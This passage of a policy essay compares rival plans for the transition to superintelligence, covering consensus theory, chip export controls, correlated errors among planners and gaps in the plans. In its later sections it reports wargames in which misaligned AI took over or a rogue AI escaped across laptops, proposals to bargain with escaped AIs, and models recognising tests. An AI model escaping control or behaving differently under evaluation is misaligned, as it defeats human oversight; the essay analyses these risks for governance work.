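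Funding for alignment research has wide support largely because it involves little sacrifice. The grants are tiny compared with the industry's spending, and they don't require a company to delay a product or a country to give up its lead. Each group can also expect the research to help its own plan. OpenAI contributes to the British fund, even though the research might one day show that OpenAI's own systems are unsafe.

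Applying alignment research would cost more than funding it. Kokotajlo compares alignment to seat belts and airbags, which make every car more expensive. An aligned model might need extra compute, longer training or several restarts, and he doubts anyone could build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

A treaty could make the commitment more binding. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the United States and China must do equal amounts of safety research and verify each other's. In the model, this requirement lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6% for a 36-month pause, and makes both countries more willing to stay in the deal because cooperating is safer. But the model assumes that the research works, which Soares disputes, and its starting risk is far below Kokotajlo's 15%.

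The plans disagree most about how long to wait for results. MIRI would wait decades if necessary, Plan A calls for about one decade, and Aschenbrenner would wait perhaps only months. The White House asks for the research but does not require any company to wait for the results.

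## Agreement on means between plans with opposed ends

Supporters of a halt and supporters of a race can both ask for chip tracking, because neither has to accept the other's reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an action without agreeing on why it is right. For example, some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, some to keep ecosystems stable, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. All of them can support the same law.

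Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines for criminal punishment. They could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment each deserved. They also could not set sentences by their deterrent effect, because no data linked small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. So they dropped both theories and relied mainly on the average sentences that judges had given in the past. Their agreement did not guarantee a good result, because if past judges had been ignorant or prejudiced, the guidelines would repeat their mistakes.

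People can also agree on a general principle and disagree about what it requires. Legislators, for example, may tell an agency to make "reasonable" rules and leave it to decide what is reasonable. The shared call for more alignment research is closer to this kind of agreement, because the dispute begins when someone has to choose which research to fund.

### Consensus and bargains

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, by the philosopher John Rawls (1987), is about agreement on principles of justice. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of religious freedom, which the Catholic Church endorsed in 1965 on the basis of human dignity. An atheist might defend the same freedom for other reasons.

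Rawls contrasts this with a bargain, or modus vivendi, such as a treaty that hostile states keep only while it serves their interests. To tell the two apart, one can ask whether a group would still support the arrangement if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test, because both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy.

| Kind of agreement | What people share | What could end it |
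|---|---|---|
| Incompletely theorized agreement | An action | A new case in which their reasons point to different actions |
| Overlapping consensus | Moral principles | A change in their moral beliefs |
| Plain bargain | A temporary interest | A shift in power or interests |

Supporters of rival transition plans may accept some measures only as part of a bargain. If supporters of a race gained full control of American policy, for example, they might keep the chip registry but refuse to admit Chinese inspectors.

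The legal idea also does not fully apply to superintelligence. Sunstein thinks incompletely theorized agreements suit courts partly because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world" and may win a later case. The losers of a dispute about superintelligence may not get another chance. If America won the race that Aschenbrenner wanted, MIRI could not ask for a halt afterwards. Such agreements are therefore safest for steps that leave both plans possible.

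### The case for them in AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed these agreements for a different divide, between researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful systems. They argued that the two groups should set aside a theoretical dispute if nobody is likely to resolve it soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support limits on AI tools that manipulate what people believe, one to protect citizens from surveillance and manipulation now, and the other to stop a future government from making its values permanent.

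Stix and Maas warn that politicians may treat divided experts as just more interest groups. They think the field of nanotechnology lost a chance to influence policy because two of its researchers, Drexler and Smalley, quarrelled in public in 2003. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues. Their work helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases are hand-picked, so they show that unity can help but not how often it does. The treaty also illustrates Rawls's point about bargains, since the United States withdrew from it in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

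Stix and Maas give three cautions of their own:

- The agreement may be brittle. If nobody has examined the underlying dispute, nobody knows which future question will reopen it.
- It is a stopgap. Two groups that quickly settle on one policy may end a conversation that would have led them both to a better one.
- It may be too vague. If the groups agree only that companies should develop AI "responsibly", they hide their disagreement and still have no policy.

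They also acknowledge that their argument assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute.

These cautions, together with Rawls's test, suggest three conditions under which agreement on a measure is likely to last:

1. The measure looks the same in detail. The parties want the same rule for the same people.
2. The measure does not shift bargaining power between the parties. If it did, the winners would have less reason to cooperate and the losers would have a reason to leave.
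3. The fork where the parties part comes late. They can carry out most of the measure before they have to choose between their plans.

Testing sewage for new diseases meets all three, since supporters of a halt and supporters of diffusion could share laboratories for years without either side gaining power over the other. Export controls are a much harder case.

### Export controls as a low-regret measure

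In October 2022, the United States introduced broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy discussions at first concerned misuse of advanced AI by anyone, and only later focused on China.

The Institute for Progress includes tighter controls on both chips and equipment among its 23 low-regret measures. It supports three bills:

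- The MATCH Act would extend controls to the whole of China for a type of machine that prints fine patterns on chips (deep-ultraviolet immersion equipment). The US government would have to persuade its allies to join or act alone.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the restrictions on the most advanced chips into law.
- The Chip Security Act would require chips to have a way of verifying their location.

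The Institute for Progress argues that because chips are scarce, every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American organisations. If so, blocking a sale costs the United States little, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. The cost would rise if factories caught up with demand, because chipmakers would then lose sales they couldn't make up elsewhere.

Marsh is unsure whether chip controls do more good than harm, and reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. The main difficulty is how the controls would affect a deal with China. Suppose a deal would be worth 10 units in total, and each country would sign only if its share were worth at least as much as what it expects from a race. The figures below are invented.

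| Situation | Value of a race to America | Value of a race to China | Left to divide in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Controls mainly hurt China | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Controls mainly help America | 9 | 2 | −1 |

If the controls mainly hurt China, there is more room for a deal, and America can demand better terms. If they mainly help America, no deal satisfies both countries. That could happen if a longer lead gave American companies time for safety work and so made a race look less dangerous. Losing the deal would matter less if the race really had become safer, but the American government might overestimate how much safer its lead had made it.

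Marsh thinks a stronger American position could lead a reluctant China to negotiate, but if both countries already wanted a deal, it could prevent one. Chip controls also reward smuggling, which leaves more hidden chips for inspectors to find, and they encourage China to make its own chips. Marsh finds controls on chipmaking equipment "somewhat more promising" because they delay Chinese chip production, although they may speed the growth of China's own equipment industry in the long run.

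### Evidence on the effects

The controls do seem to restrict Chinese companies. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan reported that Chinese AI developers, especially startups, were short of computing power. But Chan attributed the shortage to limited capital as well as export controls, so it does not show how much the controls achieved by themselves.

Controls on equipment have probably worked better than controls on chips. The Institute for Progress, which advocates tightening both, credits the equipment controls with America's very large lead in producing AI compute and blames gaps in the chip controls for America's much smaller lead in available compute.

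Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that about $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in three months. If each chip cost $40,000, that would be about 25,000 chips, and inspectors would have to find all of them before they could verify a deal.

The evidence on Chinese production is harder to interpret. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell some high-end chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) notes that the Chinese authorities would reportedly limit purchases of some of these chips and exclude them from subsidies. A government desperate for American chips probably wouldn't do that. The earlier controls may have convinced China that it needed its own supply,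 as Marsh feared, or China may have wanted one anyway. Either way, relaxing the controls may not undo their effect.

The controls would extend the American lead by less time than the compute figures suggest. The Institute for Progress expects that increasing the American compute advantage from tenfold to more than a hundredfold would add only several months. Aschenbrenner thinks several months might be enough to make a superintelligence safe, but MIRI thinks the work may take decades, so on its view the extra months would help little without a halt.

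Supporters of diffusion reject the premise that America should deny advanced AI to its rival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to take decades to make full use of AI, so a few months' lead in building models would matter little. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that without the prospect of superintelligence, the toughest controls are not justified and sales with checks on customers are reasonable. Buterin's "soft pause" would reduce the compute available to everyone, including Americans, rather than deny it to one country.

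### Where the agreement breaks down

Even supporters of some controls want different rules. The Institute for Progress would use location checks to catch smugglers and allow more sales to allies. Marsh would allow exports of chips with suitable verification mechanisms, to give buyers a reason to want those mechanisms. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put American chips under monitoring as well. Supporters of each proposal could back research on location checks, but they would disagree about who may buy the chips.

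Export controls are also meant to shift bargaining power. The Institute for Progress counts greater leverage over China as a benefit. The controls could also weaken the position of Americans who want a deal, because a larger lead makes racing more attractive.

The choice between plans also comes early. Factories that China builds in response to the controls will remain even if America later lifts the controls, and smuggled chips will stay hidden. So a government that may want a deal later has to consider the effect on that deal before it tightens the controls. In July 2025 the White House's Action Plan called for chip tracking to protect the American lead, but five months later the president offered to sell China some of the chips that gave America that lead.

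Export controls may be worth having under some plans, but calling them "low-regret" assumes a choice of plan. An American government that expects to race can reasonably see the controls as a precaution with little downside, while one that hopes for a deal may find that they seriously hinder its plan even if they cost the industry nothing.

### Whether a measure can stand without its plan

Caleb Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, doubts that many useful intermediate goals suit every plan, because a policy's usefulness "often turns on the broader plan". For example, in "dominance", one country keeps a large lead, so knowledge of how to build advanced AI must spread slowly. In "immunization", which resembles d/acc, society builds up its defences, and faster diffusion helps more people get them. Strict secrecy would therefore support dominance and could hinder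 immunization. Parikh does not expect everyone to adopt a single plan, but he wants people to explain which plan their work would serve.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, is more optimistic about incomplete measures. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt calls the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation" and says that a poor version could develop into a better one. He thinks that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest of the plan.

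Both could be right, because Greenblatt is judging incomplete versions of Plan A by Plan A's own aims, while Parikh is asking whether a measure designed for one plan would help another. Greenblatt's claim also depends on which parts a government carries out. If the United States tracked every chip but kept its research secret and tightened its export controls, it would have carried out part of Plan A while giving China little reason to join.

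Marsh suggests a better partial step, in which America and China would first agree to tell each other about their progress in AI and verify each other's large data centres, without yet limiting what either may build. The same rules would apply to both countries, and they could decide later whether to slow down. Aschenbrenner's supporters would probably still refuse, because America would have to tell its rival how far ahead it was.

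## Common origins and correlated errors

Two planners who want the same measure for different reasons can still be making the same mistake about it. A shared mistake is more likely if they learned about the measure from the same colleagues and papers, as many transition planners did, and their agreement is then weaker evidence that the measure works.

### What eight opinions are worth

Suppose n equally accurate people estimate the same quantity, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

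effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance, a measure of how widely an estimate scatters around the truth. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. The average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates.

If the errors in eight plans have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the plans count as 8/(1 + 7ρ) independent plans. That is eight if ρ is 0, about 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and one if ρ is 1. Publishing more plans would hardly help at a correlation of 0.5, because the effective number never reaches two.

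The difference affects how confident a reader should be. Suppose a planner is twice as likely to endorse a measure that works as one that doesn't, and a reader starts with even odds. Eight independent endorsements would make the reader 99.6% confident that the measure works. As a rough guide, 1.8 endorsements would make the reader only about 77% confident.

Nobody has measured ρ for transition plans, so 0.5 is only an illustration. ρ is a correlation between errors, not between opinions. Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, since two accountants who add up the same column correctly will get the same total even if they have never met.

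### Independent lies

The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for trusting agreement among models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Any usable model of a living population leaves things out, so a result may come from the simplifications rather than the biology. Levins therefore proposed building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share.

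Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993) that if one of the models is true, then whatever they all predict is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether one is true, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. The agreement may come from a shared assumption. Transition plans raise the same problem. If one of the eight plans were right about every measure, any measure that is harmless according to all eight would be harmless, even if the other seven had copied that plan. But nobody knows whether any of the plans is right about every measure.

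Wendy Parker concluded in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that agreement among today's climate models does not alone make their shared prediction likely, because nobody has shown that the models cover enough of the uncertainty or err independently. Physics and measurements also support the conclusion that greenhouse gases warm the planet, so this is no reason to doubt it.

Climate scientists have also studied how their models are related. Masson and Knutti, in *Climate Model Genealogy* (2011), grouped models by the similarity of their output and found that models from the same centre, or with the same atmospheric component, tended to fall close together. Pennell and Reichler, in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), compared 24 models with the twentieth-century climate and estimated that together they held about as much information as 7.5 to 9 independent models. In the formula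 above, an average correlation of less than 0.1 would be enough to cause this drop.

Pennell and Reichler could compare the models with a century of measurements. There is no record of past transitions to superintelligence to compare the plans with, so the best available substitute is to look at who the planners are and where they got their ideas.

### The planners' shared history

Kokotajlo, who wants a slowdown, and Aschenbrenner, who wanted a race, both used to work at OpenAI. Larsen, Plan A's lead author, did safety research at MIRI, according to the AI Futures Project. Two other authors, Dean and Halstead, were fellows at IAPS, the institute that published proposals for securing AI data centres. Marsh, who argued for a chip registry, is a visiting fellow at Constellation, a research centre where the AI Futures Project's managing director once worked.

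Many of these people also read one another's drafts. MIRI thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for feedback on its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It also thanks Naci Cankaya, who designs network taps for verification. Barnett and Scher thank Cankaya too, along with Ajeya Cotra of METR and Lisa Thiergart, a co-author of the SL5 security standard. Both MIRI texts include a disclaimer that these readers do not necessarily endorse them. But few people work on technical verification, so the planners have hardly anyone else to ask.

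The deterrence plan is closer to this circle than its conclusions suggest. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite MIRI on verification and RAND's 2024 report on weight security. They also thank the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, as do Barnett and Scher. The SL5 Task Force and several other groups also use RAND's security levels, so part of the agreement about protecting weights goes back to a single report.

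Funding provides further links. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. The fund's main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also thank Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, who both helped found the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose largest donor is Buterin. Donors can influence the field without dictating anyone's conclusions, because their funding also determines which questions people work on.

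Even rivals without such ties read and answer one another. Barnett and Scher built their scenarios partly on the writings of Aschenbrenner and Buterin and on work on deterrence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. These exchanges can expose mistakes, but they also spread a common list of options. A writer who answers a proposal for chip tracking is less likely to think of a measure that nobody has proposed.

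Language models may become another common source. MIRI used them for background research and some drafting of its treaty, although people wrote the vast majority of the text. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that forecasting systems from different organisations "may independently arrive at similar forecasts", which would increase trust. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

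All this makes some correlation between the plans' errors very likely, but not complete correlation. Soares says, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that MIRI and the AI Futures Project "agree on quite a lot", but he doubts that Plan A would work. Larsen moved from MIRI to a project that wants AI systems to do most of the alignment research, an approach MIRI considers reckless.

### Support from outside the circle

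Narayanan and Kapoor come from a different background. Narayanan studied how companies collect personal data, and Kapoor previously worked at Facebook, Columbia University and a Swiss technical university. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which is concerned mainly with free speech, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They reason from the history of earlier technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they reject scenarios of very fast progress altogether. If they and MIRI reach the same conclusion about a measure, a shared mistake is probably not the reason.

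Some critics of Plan A also accept parts of the shared list. The technologist Ramez Naam calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism" and doubts that AI can improve itself explosively, but favours independent audits of AI companies and more work on safety.

The White House has its own advisers, intelligence agencies and aims, so its support for a measure also counts for more than another endorsement from the circle. But it is not wholly independent. MIRI sent it a submission in March 2025, four months before the Action Plan appeared, and Rodriguez and Cox mention that Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*.

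Other governments seem to be converging as well. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva security institute GCSP, argues that similar rules are "emerging independently" in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi. The best examples are rules on testing models before release and reporting serious incidents.

These plans do not appear to be fully independent. South Korea, a Chinese standards committee and an American bill all use a threshold of about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to identify the most powerful models. The number is arbitrary and a 2023 US executive order had already used it, so it is unlikely that each chose it separately. There are personal links too, since the Shanghai AI Lab developed its testing rules with Concordia, whose founder, Brian Tse, wrote a 2020 paper on trustworthy AI with researchers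 at OpenAI and elsewhere. Chinese officials still had to decide that the idea suited China, so their support is some independent evidence for it.

The broadest coalition formed in March 2026, when the conservative Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious groups signed a declaration of 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). These signatories have little in common with AI researchers or with one another, but the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate the text. The specific demands that Dawn lists are a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. None of these is among the six shared measures. The declaration is therefore good evidence that public concern is wide, but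 weak evidence for specific measures such as a chip registry.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much the outsiders matter. The next table treats the plans from Narayanan and Kapoor and from the White House as fully independent. It puts the other six plans in one circle with a correlation of 0.5, although Buterin has looser ties to the rest, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse.

| Measure | Plans that ask for it | Inside the circle | Outside | Effective number |
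|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparation | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Weight security | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Alignment research | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Chip tracking | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Government testing | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Reporting duties | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

Weight security has five supporters and government testing only three, but testing ranks higher because two of its supporters are outsiders. This order is fragile because Narayanan and Kapoor's support for testing, reporting and alignment research comes from the joint essay, which they wrote with members of the circle. Without those three endorsements, testing falls to 2, alignment research to 2.3 and reporting duties to 1.3, and only emergency preparation stays well ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful about chip tracking, and because they are outside the circle, their doubt deserves more attention than a fourth endorsement from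 within it.

Claims with a common origin can still be true. Nearly all astronomers learned from similar textbooks, for example, and they are right that the Earth goes round the Sun. Some of the shared measures also have direct arguments in their favour that anyone can check. One argument for protecting model weights is that a developer can't recall them once they are stolen. Common origins are a reason to examine such arguments instead of counting the people who accept them.

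### A forecast that both sides shared

The joint essay is a rare test because its six authors made forecasts as well as policy proposals together. In Asterisk in 2025, they agreed that the world would probably still look much the same in early 2029, and that AI systems would not be able to "independently discover new science".

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. They said the main ideas were "entirely generated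 by AI", as quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Whether the forecast has failed depends on what "independently" means. Khanna, Putterman and Song checked, simplified and clarified what the AI had produced. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If a discovery counts as independent when its main ideas come from AI, the forecast failed by November 2026, more than two years early. If an AI system must also choose the question and confirm the answer without human help, these results do not refute the forecast.

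One could also object that mathematics is not science in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant. They expected the need for real-world data to slow AI down, but a proof needs very little, and a computer can check it, which it can't do for a new drug. So the forecast may still hold for laboratory science. Even so, few readers in 2025 would have thought it allowed for results like these within about a year.

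The authors' other shared forecasts have had mixed results so far. In the table, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans.

| Shared forecast in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Still plausible |
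| Until strong AGI, AI will not work by itself for long periods | Doubtful, since teams of agents now work for days |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Failed, except on a strict reading |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open |

The forecast about simple tasks looks sound. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and slightly altered questions. The joint essay judged AI's unreliability well but underestimated its best work.

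A single miss is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, especially as the *AI 2027* team said they agreed "only barely", but it is a more interesting example of how rivals come to share an error. All six authors had seen the same models in 2025 and worked from one draft. The side that expected faster progress had also just moved its forecasts later. Between April 2025 and the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. By November 2026 their group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The two sides therefore agreed partly because they wrote the essay while one of them was temporarily more cautious.

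### Policy premises that could fail the same way

An error about how fast AI will advance would affect almost every plan at once. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach its standard quickly by 2028 or 2029, Plan A has its deal in 2029, and Winter and Bullock think governments need years to build the capacity for oversight. If dangerous systems arrive well before then, all of these preparations will be late, even though rival planners agreed on them.

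The planners also rely heavily on the premise that advanced AI needs a great deal of compute. Barnett and Scher say "a large fraction of AI governance research and regulation" rests on it, and that priorities would have to change substantially if it proved false. MIRI concedes that its treaty may rely too heavily on this premise. It sees early signs of change in models that improve by computing for longer when they answer, as well as through larger training runs. Marsh's plan for finding existing chips depends on data centres staying large and hot.

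Governments have built the same premise into their thresholds. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take less than 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years. It would then fall below the threshold for MIRI's ban on large training runs, as well as the governments' much looser limits. Unlike MIRI, the governments that use the higher figure have no plan to restrict the research behind this trend. The GCSP commentary recommends reviewing the threshold as methods improve, but this would help only if officials could still detect the smaller runs.

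Testing has its own weak premise, that a model shows what it can do, and models increasingly recognise tests.

Governments might hope that if one shared measure fails, another will make up for it, but this is less likely if the measures fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same issue about technical safeguards. Suppose each of three measures has a 10% chance of failing. All three will fail one time in 1,000 if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if each measure fails only when the same premise is false.

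Chip registries, caps on training runs and reporting rules with a compute threshold all depend on the compute premise, so adopting all three gives little protection if that premise is wrong. A government could get more protection by adding measures that do not depend on it. Barnett and Scher suggest protecting algorithmic secrets and keeping track of the relatively few people with the necessary skills. Secure software and early detection of epidemics would also still be useful if a dangerous model needed only a handful of chips.

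## What almost all the plans leave out

Planners who learn from the same colleagues can make the same mistakes and overlook the same problems. These omissions matter even to a government that only wants to carry out the shared measures, because a measure that is useful under one kind of government can be harmful under another.

### A test for absence

In this section, a subject is nearly absent if at most one of the eight texts proposes who should do what about it. The other texts may never mention the subject, may mention it without proposing a measure, or may consider a measure and reject it, so a nearly absent subject hasn't necessarily been overlooked.

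| Subject | Treatment in the plans | Nearly absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a pause | MIRI suggests conditions; Plan A leaves it to bargaining | Provisionally yes |
| Checks on the government in charge | Plan A develops some; MIRI mentions some | Provisionally yes |
| Response to stolen weights or an escaped AI | Plan A would trade with escaped AIs; Barnett and Scher raise the question | Provisionally yes |
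| A say for other countries | MIRI and Plan A offer them benefits but little power | Provisionally yes |
| Public consent | Plan A would inform voters | Provisionally yes |
| Stalled progress | Narayanan and Kapoor plan for slow change | Provisionally yes |
| Government seizure of AI companies | Aschenbrenner expected a government project; Barnett and Scher reject one | Provisionally yes |
| Moral status of AI systems | Plan A and MacAskill and Moorhouse propose measures | No |

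If two of the eight texts discuss a subject in depth, it is not nearly absent. Confirming that a subject is nearly absent would require a complete search of all eight, but these ratings rest mainly on the halt, Plan A, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). "Provisionally yes" therefore means only that no second in-depth discussion is known.

Some plans cover subjects that sound too remote for a policy plan. Plan A includes a citizen's dividend for people whose jobs AI takes over, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. It also has a supplement on governing space, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want early work on property claims there. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project kept its ideas about auctioning galaxies out of the main text because they might put off policymakers in Washington. A plan's main text can therefore omit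 subjects that its writers have considered.

### Ending a pause

Only a plan that includes a pause needs a way to end one, so this gap mainly concerns the halt and Plan A. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The treaty's possible conditions for lifting the halt include success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty leaves details open to debate, such as how many years of successful research would be enough.

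The AI Futures Project's Plan A could extend its pause if alignment remained unsolved. A critic of the project points out that countries would decide what is too dangerous by "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". The critic suspects that the plan has no fixed procedure because China would reject any rule that America would accept. The AI Futures Project debated how much structure to impose and chose to let governments handle each case as it arose.

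Late in the scenario, AI systems would also help decide. Around 2040, people would give systems they considered fully aligned the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders continued to make policy. Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if those systems then advised taking that long to make superintelligence safe. But if people were wrong about the systems' alignment, they could not trust that advice either.

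Who decides when to end a pause could matter as much as the technical test for ending it. Suppose that in any year each of two governments has a 10% chance of wanting to resume, independently of the other. The pause has about a 12% chance of lasting a decade if either government can end it alone, and about a 90% chance if both have to want to resume in the same year. These figures are invented, but they show how two treaties with the same safety conditions could produce pauses of very different lengths. Requiring a joint decision, however, could let one government block development after researchers had made it safe.

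In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo describes a role-playing exercise in which governments restricted compute for years but made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI systems took over. Something similar happened in roughly two exercises. If the governments had published a test for resuming development, the new administration would at least have had to explain why it was ignoring it.

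Planners may postpone deciding what should end a pause because starting one seems more urgent, or because a strict test would make a temporary halt look permanent. Larsen lists several conditions that different versions of a halt might use, including alignment progress, lie detectors and the enhancement of human intelligence. Supporters of a halt could disagree completely about which of these should end it. Writing about good long-term futures does not fill the gap either. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that such writing tends to describe the outcome and skip the dangerous period before it.

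### Checks on the government in charge

Plan A has the most developed checks on the government that runs it. Its open research would make training a secret loyalty into AI systems as hard for a president as for a company. Companies in several countries would have comparable models, and honest AI advisers would help voters recognise propaganda. MIRI's treaty covers this more briefly, suggesting multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. That would make it harder for one country to dominate the others, but would do less to stop a government from abusing its power at home.

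Kokotajlo does not think transparency would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. In one exercise, developers solved alignment, but the American president took absolute power and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world. Europe and many Americans tried to stop them, apparently without much success. The exercise is a reason not to rely on America and China to check each other, because both governments may gain by dropping a safeguard. A commenter on the critic's post asks why China would insist on Plan A's privacy promises if both governments could do without them.

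Kokotajlo also suggests replacing some mass surveillance with AI auditors. An auditor would search a person's data, answer one permitted question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then delete itself. This would protect privacy only if someone outside the government controlled the list of permitted questions, because otherwise officials could ask who was organising a protest.

The gap is partly due to limited expertise. Larsen says that American governance is further outside the team's field than the rest of Plan A, and invites proposals for a regulator that the industry could not capture. The intended audience may be another reason, since planners who need a president's support have little incentive to dwell on how a president might abuse the plan. Planners' priorities also matter. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that people who most fear extreme misuse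 will tolerate more concentrated power.

The following invented case shows how shared measures could do harm without such checks:

1. A law requires companies to tell the government's testing agency about their models and safeguards. The agency passes the information to the president's office.
2. The office learns that one company's model refuses to help track political opponents. A rival company has agreed to remove that refusal from its own model.
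3. The agency announces that the uncooperative model has crossed a secret danger threshold. Nobody outside the government can check the claim.
4. The president uses an emergency power to shut the model down, and government departments switch to the rival's.

Together, the reporting duty, the testing agency and the emergency power have removed the model that would have refused. If the agency had to publish its threshold and results, outsiders could challenge the false claim. If the evidence were too dangerous to publish, a judge with access to it could review the order. CAISI reportedly has an informal channel to the White House, which makes the first step realistic.

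In the earlier invented scores, testing averages 2 normally and −5 under a government that abuses it. With those scores, testing would do more harm than good on average if the chance of such a government were above about 29%. A government that wants testing to be robust therefore has to create the checks along with the agency.

### After a theft or an escape

The plans concentrate on preventing an AI from escaping. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises, and three or four ended in nearly the same way, with a rogue AI moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. Its escape had frightened governments into closing most data centres, but America, China or both were secretly running a small project on smuggled chips. In each of these exercises, the players ran out of time before finding out what would happen next.

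Plan A would prepare to trade with an escaped AI instead of treating it purely as an enemy. It would also pay AI systems for work and store their weights instead of deleting them, which would give governments something to offer. But too generous an offer would reward escape, so the terms would have to be better for the AI than hiding but worse than never having escaped. The AI would also have to believe that governments would keep their promise.

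Stolen weights raise different problems, because the thief may be a government. In the scenario, countries quickly become confident in their protections and resume development in January 2030. Larsen says the date could slip, but the plan depends to some extent on countries eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. If a theft happened anyway, a response plan like the one Hastings-Woodhouse recommends would have to specify who searches for the chips running the stolen model, who warns its likely targets and who decides whether to give defenders early access to the same model.

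MIRI has reason to consider this work less urgent, since it thinks people could not recover from losing control of a much more capable AI. But some losses of control are smaller, like the Hugging Face incident, and similar ones could happen while governments are still negotiating a plan.

### Countries other than America and China

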